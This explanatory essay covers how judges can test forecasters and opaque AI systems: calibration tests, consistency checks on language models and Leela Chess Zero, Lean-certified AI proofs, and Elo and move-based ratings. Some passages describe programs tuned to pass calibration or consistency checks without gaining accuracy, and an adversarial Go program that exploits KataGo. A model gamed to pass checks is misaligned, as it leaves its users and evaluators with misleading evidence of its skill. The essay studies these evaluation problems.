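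*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test that a forecaster can easily pass without any knowledge. The judge compares the forecaster with a benchmark, such as a fair coin, and passes anyone who gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences, and the fair coin gives each a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. The forecaster fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, so the probability of passing is about 99.9%.

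The judge could stop this trick by demanding that the forecaster give the actual sequence at least 20 times the benchmark's probability. If the weather behaves like a fair coin, no strategy can achieve that more than one time in 20. But an expert who knows that the weather behaves like a fair coin will always fail, because the expert's probabilities are the same as the benchmark's. The stricter test is harder to pass without knowledge, but it no longer guarantees that every true expert will pass.

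### Asking for a whole theory in advance

In a day-by-day test, forecasters never have to say what they would have forecast if the weather had been different, but a judge can ask for more than daily forecasts. In *A True Expert Knows which Question Should be Asked*, Dekel and Feinberg (2004) have the expert name a set of infinite weather sequences that is sure to contain the real one but is "small" in a technical sense, such as all the sequences in which the long-run frequency of rain is two thirds. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires a complete theory that gives a probability of rain after every possible history, including histories that never occur.

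Pomatto's slides illustrate the idea with swans. An expert announces a theory about an endless series of white and black swans. The judge uses it to calculate a number n such that, according to the theory, there is less than a 1% chance that the first n swans will all be white and a black one will turn up later. If that happens, the judge rejects the theory. A true expert therefore has less than a 1% chance of being rejected.

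Suppose an ignorant forecaster chooses at random between two theories, one that gives each swan a 50% probability of being white and one that gives it 90%. The judge's numbers are 7 and 44, the lengths of the shortest runs of white swans that have a probability below 1% under each theory (0.5⁷ and 0.9⁴⁴). If the first 44 swans are white and the 45th is black, the judge rejects both theories, so choosing at random does not help the forecaster. The same is true of any finite list of theories, because the judge will reject them all after a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one.

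The test can't be manipulated in Sandroni's sense, because no strategy is safe on every sequence. But if the second swan is black, the judge will accept almost any theory, and if every swan is white, the test never ends. Olszewski and Sandroni's more elaborate test makes the set of sequences that expose an ignorant forecaster "large" in the same technical sense, but that doesn't make those sequences likely. They note that for any finite list of possible processes, an ignorant forecaster can still find a strategy that is very likely to pass under all of them.

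A machine might meet the demand for a whole theory more easily than a person could. If a developer freezes a forecasting program and its inputs are simple enough to invent, a judge can run it on histories that never happened. This is much harder with a language model that searches the news, because the judge would have to invent the news as well.

### Limiting what the truth could be

Judges usually know something about the process being forecast, and Pomatto shows when this is enough to test whether a forecaster has knowledge. Suppose everyone agrees that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of other days, but the chance itself is unknown. The expert must announce it in advance. The judge then compares the expert's announcement with the forecasts of an imaginary outsider who starts out treating all values as equally plausible and learns from the weather.

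If it rains on 70 of 100 days, that sequence is about 8.8 times as likely under the expert's announced value of 70% as under the outsider's forecasts. The expert did better because the outsider needed time to learn the rate. Under a guess of 50%, the sequence is less than 1/400 as likely as under the outsider's forecasts. Since no single guess is good for every possible climate, an ignorant forecaster has no safe strategy. Pomatto proves that whenever a restriction on the truth makes testing possible, some comparison of this kind will work.

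A restriction on the allowed processes is enough only if the judge can average them in a way that produces forecasts very different from those of any single process. Knowing only that the first day's chance of rain is below 25% or above 75% isn't enough, because anything is still possible after the first day. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a test for the kind of processes statisticians normally use. The expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely, and the judge then checks that prediction.

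A test that places the wrong restriction on forecasters can reject real experts. If rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, but the agreed theory excludes this, an expert who says so will be disqualified. This is a serious risk with an opaque machine, which may be valuable because it has found a pattern that the judge had ruled out.

### Setting experts against each other

A judge can use a second forecaster to expose an ignorant one without assuming anything about the process that generates the outcomes. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) call this method cross-calibration in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*. The judge groups days by what both forecasters said. If one gives a 40% chance of rain and the other 30% on the same set of days, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both forecasts.

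If rain falls every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes an ordinary calibration test. The same forecaster fails when compared with one who knows the pattern, because it always rains on the days when the second forecaster says 100% and never on the days when the second says 0%.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that when several forecasters are tested together, a true expert always passes in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails except under a set of possible processes that is "small" in the same technical sense as before. If no true expert is present, a stricter version of the test can usually stop two ignorant forecasters from both passing, but it will also fail some true experts.

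*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test that compares how much probability each of two forecasters gave to what happened, and reaches a verdict within a fixed time. If one of the two is informed, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were close to the informed ones, in which case it matters less whom the judge follows. The minimax argument fails here because only the informed expert knows which climate the rainmaker's coin selected.

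A forecaster can win a comparison without being an expert. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that rain follows a fair coin while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. Their method rightly prefers the first, whose Brier score averages 0.26 against 0.41 for the second (lower is better). But anyone could have averaged 0.25 by always saying 50%. It is therefore worth including a simple rule like this among the competitors.

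### Paying for the ability to learn

So far, an expert has been someone who knows the probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead consider experts who know how to find things out. They ask whether a judge could offer a contract that such experts would accept and charlatans would refuse.

In their contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. Suppose a treatment will either succeed or fail, and there are two theories about it. One gives success a probability of 75% and the other 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct theory three times out of four. With no idea which theory is right, a charlatan has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. The expert follows the pilot study and names the outcome that it makes less likely, which reduces the chance to

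(3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 37.5%.

Suppose the payment is €35, the penalty is €80 and the study costs €2. The charlatan expects 35 − 0.5 × 80 = −€5 and refuses. The expert, who starts with the same beliefs, expects 35 − 0.375 × 80 − 2 = €3 and accepts.

A charlatan who is sure of one theory will still accept the contract. For example, one who is convinced that success has only a 25% chance will name success and expect to earn €15. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can both attract every expert and deter every charlatan, because a charlatan might hold any belief that an expert might hold. The judge must also know roughly how much experts can learn and at what cost, and the penalty must be large enough to make learning worthwhile. The proof assumes that people care only about their average gain, but an expert who dislikes risk might refuse the contract.

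Some evidence suggests that the ability to learn matters in practice. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite research on geopolitical forecasting tournaments in which people who revised their forecasts more frequently also looked up more information and became more accurate over time. How often they revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, so a judge who scored only first forecasts would have missed the difference.

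A forecasting program has no money to lose, but the company selling it does, so a hospital could offer the company a contract of this kind. A refusal would be informative, but acceptance would be weaker evidence, since the company might be overconfident.

### Scoring AI forecasters

These theorems describe a worst case, in which the forecaster knows the test and tries to pass it with a strategy that must work even against weather chosen to defeat it. Few forecasting programs work like that. If a program was not built or trained for calibration but turned out well calibrated on varied questions, this would be some evidence that it had learned real frequencies.

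Developers, however, have a reason to try to score well on any measure that buyers use. They can easily improve calibration by relabeling a program's forecasts using its past results, much as the listener did with the cautious forecaster. Good calibration reported in a sales brochure is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, though it is still useful to anyone acting on the forecasts.

A low Brier score is harder to get without information, but the score also depends on the questions. If 2% of borrowers default, a program that assigns everyone a 2% risk scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which looks excellent, but its forecasts don't help the lender choose between applicants. On questions as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, even the best forecaster can expect a score no better than 0.25. A score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of others who answered the same questions.

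ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts by language models and people. It uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorised them. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of about 0.08 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and about 0.10 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The model did much better than guessing but worse than the best people. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so we can't tell from these figures who is ahead today.

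Cross-calibration can show where such a difference comes from. Suppose a program gives a probability of 80% on each of 200 unrelated questions, a group of good human forecasters gives 60%, and the event happens in 158 cases, or 79%. If the true rate were 60%, a result this high would rarely happen by chance. The program's Brier score is about 0.17 and the people's is about 0.20, where lower is better, so the program had information that they lacked or made better use of what they shared. Questions on which they agree can't show which of them knows more.

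The program may also have copied its forecasts. People bet on many public questions, and the betting odds are themselves a good forecast. A program that copied the odds could earn an excellent Brier score without analysing anything, but it would be no help on a question without a betting market. To check for this, the judge can compare the program's forecasts with the odds from the same day on the questions where the two differ. If the program does no better than the odds on those questions, its record is mostly evidence of the market's accuracy.

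Forecasts can be scored only once their outcomes are known. A program asked for the chance of a war by 2040 may have an excellent record on questions that closed within a month, but the judge has no scores for forecasts made so far ahead. In the meantime, the judge can check whether the program's answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

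## Checks that need no known answer

A consistency check can show that at least one of a program's answers is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a program might forecast a 60% chance that a government will fall before the end of the year and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it will survive the year. The judge may know nothing about the country, and nobody will be able to score either forecast for months. But exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so their chances must add up to 100%. The program's forecasts add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong, though the check can't show which.

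### A bet that loses either way

Someone who bets on the forecasts could lose money because of the error. Suppose one ticket pays €1 if the government falls and another pays €1 if it survives. Anyone who accepts both forecasts should consider €0.60 a fair price for the first ticket and €0.55 for the second.

| | Government falls | Government survives |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket, bought for €0.60 | +€0.40 | −€0.60 |
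| Second ticket, bought for €0.55 | −€0.55 | +€0.45 |
| Total | −€0.15 | −€0.15 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the forecasts instead added up to less than 100%, the same person would lose money by selling both tickets.

The judge can also work out a minimum error for the forecasts. A 55% chance of survival implies a 45% chance of falling, but the program's other answer was 60%. Whatever the true chance is, the two errors add up to at least 15 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more. One forecast could be exactly right, in which case the other is off by 15 points. Both could also be off by much more than that, since this check doesn't rule out a true chance of 5%.

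*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns guaranteed profit into a general measure of inconsistency. The bettor trades with an automatic dealer that raises the price of a bet as someone buys it, so the profit is smaller than with fixed prices. If a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b)).

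For forecasts of 60% and 55%, this comes to about 0.023. The study counts 0.01 or more as a failure, and two forecasts of 55% just reach that threshold. The measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 1% and 84% also miss a total of 100% by 15 points, but they score about 0.099.

### Testing software without the right answer

Software engineers had to check outputs without knowing the right answer long before language models existed. Testers normally compare a program's output with the correct output, but people often write a program because they don't know the answer. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Elaine Weyuker, 1982) discusses such programs. One remedy is to have someone else write a second program for the same task. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs is faulty.

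Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, needs only one program. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, even if the correct output is unknown. For example, the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180° minus that angle. If a program gives 0.4848 for 29° and 0.4912 for 151°, the tester can tell that it has a fault without looking up either value.

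A program that returns 0 for every angle would pass this test. It would fail a second test, which requires the squared sine of an angle and the squared sine of 90° minus that angle to add up to 1. But a program that computes sines correctly and then drops every minus sign passes both tests, although it gives 0.5 for 210° instead of −0.5. Each new test exposes some faulty programs but usually misses others.

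### One chess position, two valuations

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this method to machines whose individual decisions people can't mark as right or wrong. It first tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 meaning a draw.

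A beginner can understand the rules being checked. For instance, if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. The table shows how often Leela's two ratings differed by more than a given amount when they should have matched.

| What should leave the rating unchanged | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
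| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In a few cases, the ratings of a board and its rotated or reflected copy differed by more than 1. On this scale, a difference that large means Leela rated the player to move as winning on one board and losing on the other. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

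The large failures are rare, and the boards without pawns were artificial, so the first row doesn't show what happens in ordinary games. The second row uses positions from real games. If those are typical and the failures are unrelated, a program that makes 40 moves a game would have a gap above 0.5 in about one game in 80. Leela can therefore beat every human player and still be badly wrong about a particular position. A gap shows only that a rating is wrong, and Leela might have chosen the same good move with either rating.

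When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving its rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a search program that repeatedly modified the boards with the largest gaps, and it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. Stockfish, another very strong chess program, failed some of the checks too.

### Forecasts, bail and human rights

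The researchers then tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. Both models are several generations old, so these rates don't describe current models. The table shows how often each model scored above 0.2 on an inconsistency scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
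| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts fit together (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers quantities such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower over time. The fourth is that the two ways to calculate the chance of two events both happening must give the same answer. Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance to event A and 40% to event B. It also assigns a 30% chance to A if B happens, and 60% to B if A happens. The chance of both is then 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% calculated one way and 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% calculated the other.

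Fluri and colleagues suggested, based on GPT-4's poor result on the fourth rule, Bayes' rule, that complicated checks might keep finding errors as models improve. That may be true, but the scoring exaggerates the difference between this rule and simpler ones. For negation, a score above 0.2 means that the forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100%. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over four points also scores above 0.2.

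Language models can also answer the same question differently by chance. The researchers measured this by asking identical questions four times, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large gaps between reworded questions.

For the bail task, GPT-3.5-turbo read the records of 1,560 real defendants and decided whether to grant each one bail. The researchers made ten altered versions of each record, some with more or worse crimes and some with fewer or milder ones. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on one record but would have granted it on a worse one. Detecting this kind of error doesn't require knowing how a defendant would have behaved, so the check is useful for courts, where many outcomes are missing.

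A final experiment used a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the model's verdict only when the model had been close to undecided. But when the researchers reworded the fact the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed. Someone who tested only random changes would have thought the model very stable.

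### How much a pass or a failure shows

The judge must be sure that the rule behind each of these tests holds. Two wordings of a question may differ slightly in meaning, and a forecast that people act on can change the event it predicts. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand but accept that some faulty ones may have remained.

A failure also doesn't show which answer is wrong, but asking more questions can help. If a chess program gives the same rating to seven versions of a board and a very different one to the eighth, the eighth rating is the most likely to be wrong, though the other seven could share a fault. For a single decision, the judge may not need to know which answer is wrong. If the prostate program recommended hormones from a biopsy scan and changed its recommendation when someone turned the image upside down, the doctor would have good reason to set both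 recommendations aside.

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster who says 10% whenever the true probability is 90%, and 90% whenever it is 10%, will pass every negation check. So will a forecaster who always says 50%, and that forecaster may also be well calibrated. Still, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency can therefore be an early, imperfect sign of accuracy in models that nobody has adjusted to pass the checks.

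That sign stops being informative once developers aim for it. A few lines of code could make any program answer a negated question by subtracting its first forecast from 100%. The program would then pass every negation check, but its political forecasts would be no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues tried something similar by instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large gaps between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the result on Bayes' rule didn't improve.

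Removing an inconsistency can still be worthwhile. If the program lowers both of its forecasts about the government by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, the sum of the two squared errors drops by about 0.011 whether or not the government falls. The gain is small, however, and the judge loses a warning sign. A judge can keep that sign by using rules that the developer didn't know about.

### Answers that come with their own proof

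Sometimes a machine can supply evidence that settles whether its answer is right. This evidence is called a certificate if anyone can check it by a fixed routine, without knowing how the machine found the answer. For example, if a machine factorises 8,051 into 83 times 97, the factors are themselves the certificate, because anyone can multiply them to check the result.

Certificates can also cover practical choices. Suppose a bakery has 100 kg of flour and 70 hours of oven time. A tray of rolls uses 1 kg and one hour and earns €3, while a tray of bread uses 2 kg and one hour and earns €5. A program recommends 40 trays of rolls and 30 of bread. The baker can quickly confirm that this plan uses all the flour and oven time and earns €270, but not that it is the best plan.

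To prove that, the program adds two prices: €2 for a kilo of flour and €1 for an hour of oven time. At these prices, a tray of rolls uses €3 worth of supplies and a tray of bread €5 worth, so no tray earns more than the supplies it uses. All the supplies together are worth

(100 × €2) + (70 × €1) = €270,

so no plan can earn more than €270. The baker can check this without knowing how the program found the plan or the prices.

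Mathematical proofs are harder to check because people usually write them for experts and leave out steps. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer certify it (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, The Indian Express).

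Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that leave nothing out. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The judge has to trust the kernel but not the person or machine that wrote the proof. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

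The method works for proofs that no person could read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and reported the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

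### What the checker settled about 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and fall into 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

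The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He worries about those without Lean proofs, which are the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

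Readers have to judge those papers by reading the arguments themselves, and many find that hard. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". The model can be wrong too, so its response doesn't refute the result. A proof that passes Lean's kernel has much stronger evidence behind it, because the kernel would have rejected a false step.

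Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect whether a checked theorem is true, but without them no one can work out the model's success rate. The kernel also can't confirm OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can repeat the work with the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

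### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel establishes that a statement, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. A person still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. For example, Lean's subtraction for the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A correct Lean proof can therefore show that a − b is never negative for these numbers, which is false for ordinary subtraction. An unnoticed extra condition can also make a theorem much weaker than it looks. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so the person has less to read.

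OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, had a different mismatch. In September the company published a long paper with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the two and found that the Lean code often placed stronger conditions on the functions involved than the corresponding results in the paper did. This comparison is a consistency check, and it shows that the paper and the code don't contain the same argument.

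Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the final theorem in Lean states the problem correctly, the problem is solved. The paper's own argument might still have a gap, and a mathematician who wants to build on it can't rely on the Lean proof to rule that out.

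A judge also can't use a certificate without seeing it. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it. Other people can't check the proof until the company releases it.

### Whether the result matters

A correct theorem may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had actually found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes. Lean would have accepted those solutions because its kernel doesn't compare proofs with the literature.

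A new theorem may also teach people little. Mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). This matters more to mathematicians, who hoped a solution would bring new methods for studying fluids, than to someone who needs only the result.

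The importance of one of OpenAI's proofs became clear only when people who knew the field read it. In December, outside researchers including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the proof also settled a harder problem than the one the model was given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*.

### Why most decisions have no certificate

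A decision can have a certificate if someone can write down exactly what would make it good and there is evidence short enough to check. A school timetable qualifies when the only requirement is that no teacher or room has two classes at once. The bakery's plan also qualifies, as long as the figures for flour, oven time and earnings are right. If customers don't want 30 trays of bread, the certificate is still valid for the problem as written, but that problem differs from the bakery's real one.

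Logic alone can't show whether the prostate patient's cancer would spread without hormones, or whether a borrower will stay healthy and keep her job, so a proof can cover only part of these decisions. It might show that a lender's program never lowers an applicant's score because of a higher income, or that a hospital's program never recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug. These guarantees rule out certain mistakes, but a program that meets them can still turn down good borrowers or treat the wrong patients.

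Certificates are rare even in chess, where the rules are complete and nothing is left to chance. A program that finds a checkmate in two moves can list a winning answer to every reply, and a beginner could check the list. But to prove in the same way that a quiet opening move is best, the program would have to follow far more continuations to the end of the game than any computer could list or any person could check.

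## Measuring skill without a common scale

A beginner can't prove that a grandmaster's quiet opening move is good, but can still be almost certain that the grandmaster will win. A judge who can't assess a machine's individual choices may likewise be able to predict how well it will do, and can try to express that prediction as a number.

### Knowing who will win but not how

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explains why a stronger player's moves must be partly unpredictable. Anyone who could always predict Garry Kasparov's next chess move could play at least as well as Kasparov by making the same moves.

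*Belief in Intelligence* (2008) adds a second player, Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not in the running for the world title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell him apart from Kasparov by their moves. In any position, his best guess for either man is the move he himself thinks is best. Yet if they play each other, he expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is better shows only in the probabilities he gives to a Kasparov win, a draw, and a win for Mr. G.

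An observer can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game without predicting his moves, because Kasparov chooses moves that lead to a win. Similarly, a visitor in a strange city can't tell whether the friend driving him to the airport will turn left or right at the next junction, but he can be confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took different streets. He needs to know that the friend wants to get him there and can find the way.

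Unpredictability alone is not a sign of skill. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for every position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each possible move, and having a computer pick moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast for the computer's next move is then always the same as his forecast for Kasparov's, but he would expect to beat the computer easily. Suppose he gives Kasparov a 3% chance on each move of leaving his queen undefended. The chance that the computer will do so at least once in 40 moves is then 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%. Yudkowsky should expect to lose if Kasparov makes such a move, because Kasparov has probably seen something that makes the sacrifice work, but to win if the computer makes it at random.

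Readers objected that mindless things can have predictable results too. A pinball takes an unpredictable path and still drops into the hole at the bottom. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost, pointed out that nobody can predict a single coin flip, but the share of heads over many flips will be close to half. That prediction is safe because more than 99% of all possible sequences of 1,000 flips contain between 45% and 55% heads, so it rules out almost nothing. The pinball rolls downhill and comes to rest somewhere else if someone blocks the hole, whereas a driver who finds a road closed takes another route to the same destination.

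A thermostat adjusts to changing conditions to keep a room at 20°C, although nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on. A system that reaches the same result despite disturbances must be steering toward it somehow, but the mechanism may be very simple. To find out how skilled the system is, the judge also needs to know how hard the result was to achieve. In a game, the opponent's strength provides that information.

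### What an Elo rating measures

The Elo system, named after Arpad Elo, gives each player a number from which anyone can calculate the expected score between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400)).

For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 per game. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

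After each game, the ratings change according to

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score),

where K determines how quickly they move. If K is 20, a player who beats someone 400 points weaker gains 1.8 points, and one who loses to the same opponent drops 18.2. A player whose rating is already right will gain and lose about equally over time.

*Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess* describes an older formula under which a player rated 200 points above the opposition had to score 75% to keep that rating. The required score rose linearly with the rating gap, so a lead of 400 points would have required 100%. A cap therefore ensured that every win earned at least a point or two. The modern curve gives 76% for a gap of 200 points and never quite reaches 100%.

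A judge who doesn't understand chess can calculate all this from a list of results, though the list may need to be long. A player who is 50 points stronger has an expected score of 57%. If there are no draws, it takes about 380 games to distinguish that reliably from an even match.

Predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings. If everyone's rating rose by 1,000 points, every prediction would stay the same, so we learn little from a rating of 2,000 until we know who else is in the pool. Two groups of programs that have never played each other could each have a leader rated 2,000, and one leader might be far stronger than the other. We would need some games between the groups to put them on one scale.

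The rating system also needs contests with winners, and the prostate cancer program has no opponent. Some websites that rank language models create contests by showing users two answers and asking which is better. The resulting ratings predict which model users will prefer, but users may prefer a wrong answer that reads well.

Rating each player with a single number also requires assuming that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. Suppose program A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If all three play each other equally often, they get equal ratings, and the formula predicts an even match for every pair, even though one side wins 90% of the games in each. If A and C have never met, the results put A about 382 points above B and B about 382 above C. The formula then gives A an expected score of 99% against C, when the true figure is 10%.

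Such a cycle has occurred in Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any person. By 2023 the new program was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Amateurs could easily beat the new program, but a rating based only on its games against KataGo would have placed it above every human player.

### Ratings from the moves themselves

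The Elo formula uses only the result of a chess game, although each player in a 40-move game makes 40 decisions. Giuseppe Di Fatta, Guy Haworth and Kenneth Regan rated players from those decisions in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference* (2009). They defined a range of imaginary players, from one who chooses almost at random to one who nearly always finds the best move, and used Bayes' rule to work out which one a real player's moves most resembled.

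The method starts with a strong chess program that assigns a value to every legal move. Regan's model, described in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), turns these values into probabilities that the player will choose each move, using a few numbers that describe the player's skill. The better a move is, the more likely a good player is to choose it. Regan (2024) contrasts this with insurance, where the cost of an accident doesn't affect how likely it is.

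Suppose that in a certain type of position, experts find the best move 80% of the time and club players 60%. Someone finds it in 16 positions out of 20. That record is

(0.8 ÷ 0.6)¹⁶ × (0.2 ÷ 0.4)⁴ ≈ 6.2

times as likely for an expert as for a club player. A few games might supply 20 such positions, whereas a few results would hardly affect an Elo rating.

The main principle in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* is that matching a chess program's choice is much less significant when one move clearly stands out than when many moves are nearly equal. This matters when officials suspect a player of secretly using a program. Suppose an honest grandmaster finds the obvious move 95% of the time and picks the program's choice among several nearly equal moves 25% of the time, while a cheat always copies the program. Ten matches on obvious moves would multiply the odds of cheating by only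 1 ÷ 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.7, while two matches among nearly equal moves would multiply them by 1 ÷ 0.25², or 16.

This method works only if the probabilities are realistic. In 2017 Regan reported that an expanded version of his model fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply than before, but assigned almost no probability to some moves that players had actually made. One such move could distort a calculation based on hundreds of sensible ones.

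These ratings also need a reference program stronger than the players. A weaker program may still rank them correctly, as Crafty did with the world champions, but it can't measure how much stronger than itself the best players are. Crafty would give its own moves a perfect score and a much stronger player's moves a worse one. For the strongest program in the world, the best available reference may be the same program with far more computing time.

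### Counting how rarely chance does as well

An absolute scale would not need an opponent or a stronger referee. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests measuring a result by how unlikely it is that a random choice would do equally well. The judge counts all the possible outcomes, then counts those that the system would like at least as much as the one it achieved:

optimization power in bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

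Suppose a courier can choose between 1,024 routes. A program that finds the shortest scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If it finds the fourth shortest, four routes are at least as good, counting the one it found, so it scores log₂ (1,024/4) = 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of routes that are at least as good as the one chosen. According to *Optimization* (2008), a system with 20 bits of power can hit a target of one in a million.

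The score depends on which outcomes the judge includes. If someone adds 1,024 absurd routes that pass through a neighbouring country, the shortest route scores 11 bits, although finding it is no harder. A commenter illustrated this problem with compressing the human genome. Searching all programs up to ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching those up to one gigabyte, but there are vastly more of them.

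The judge also has to know what the system prefers. After any lottery draw, someone could claim that the lottery had wanted exactly those numbers, which would make the draw look like an extraordinary feat. Yudkowsky replies that a goal is worth assuming only if it improves predictions of what happens next enough to outweigh the added complexity. Assuming that the lottery wanted those numbers doesn't help predict the next draw.

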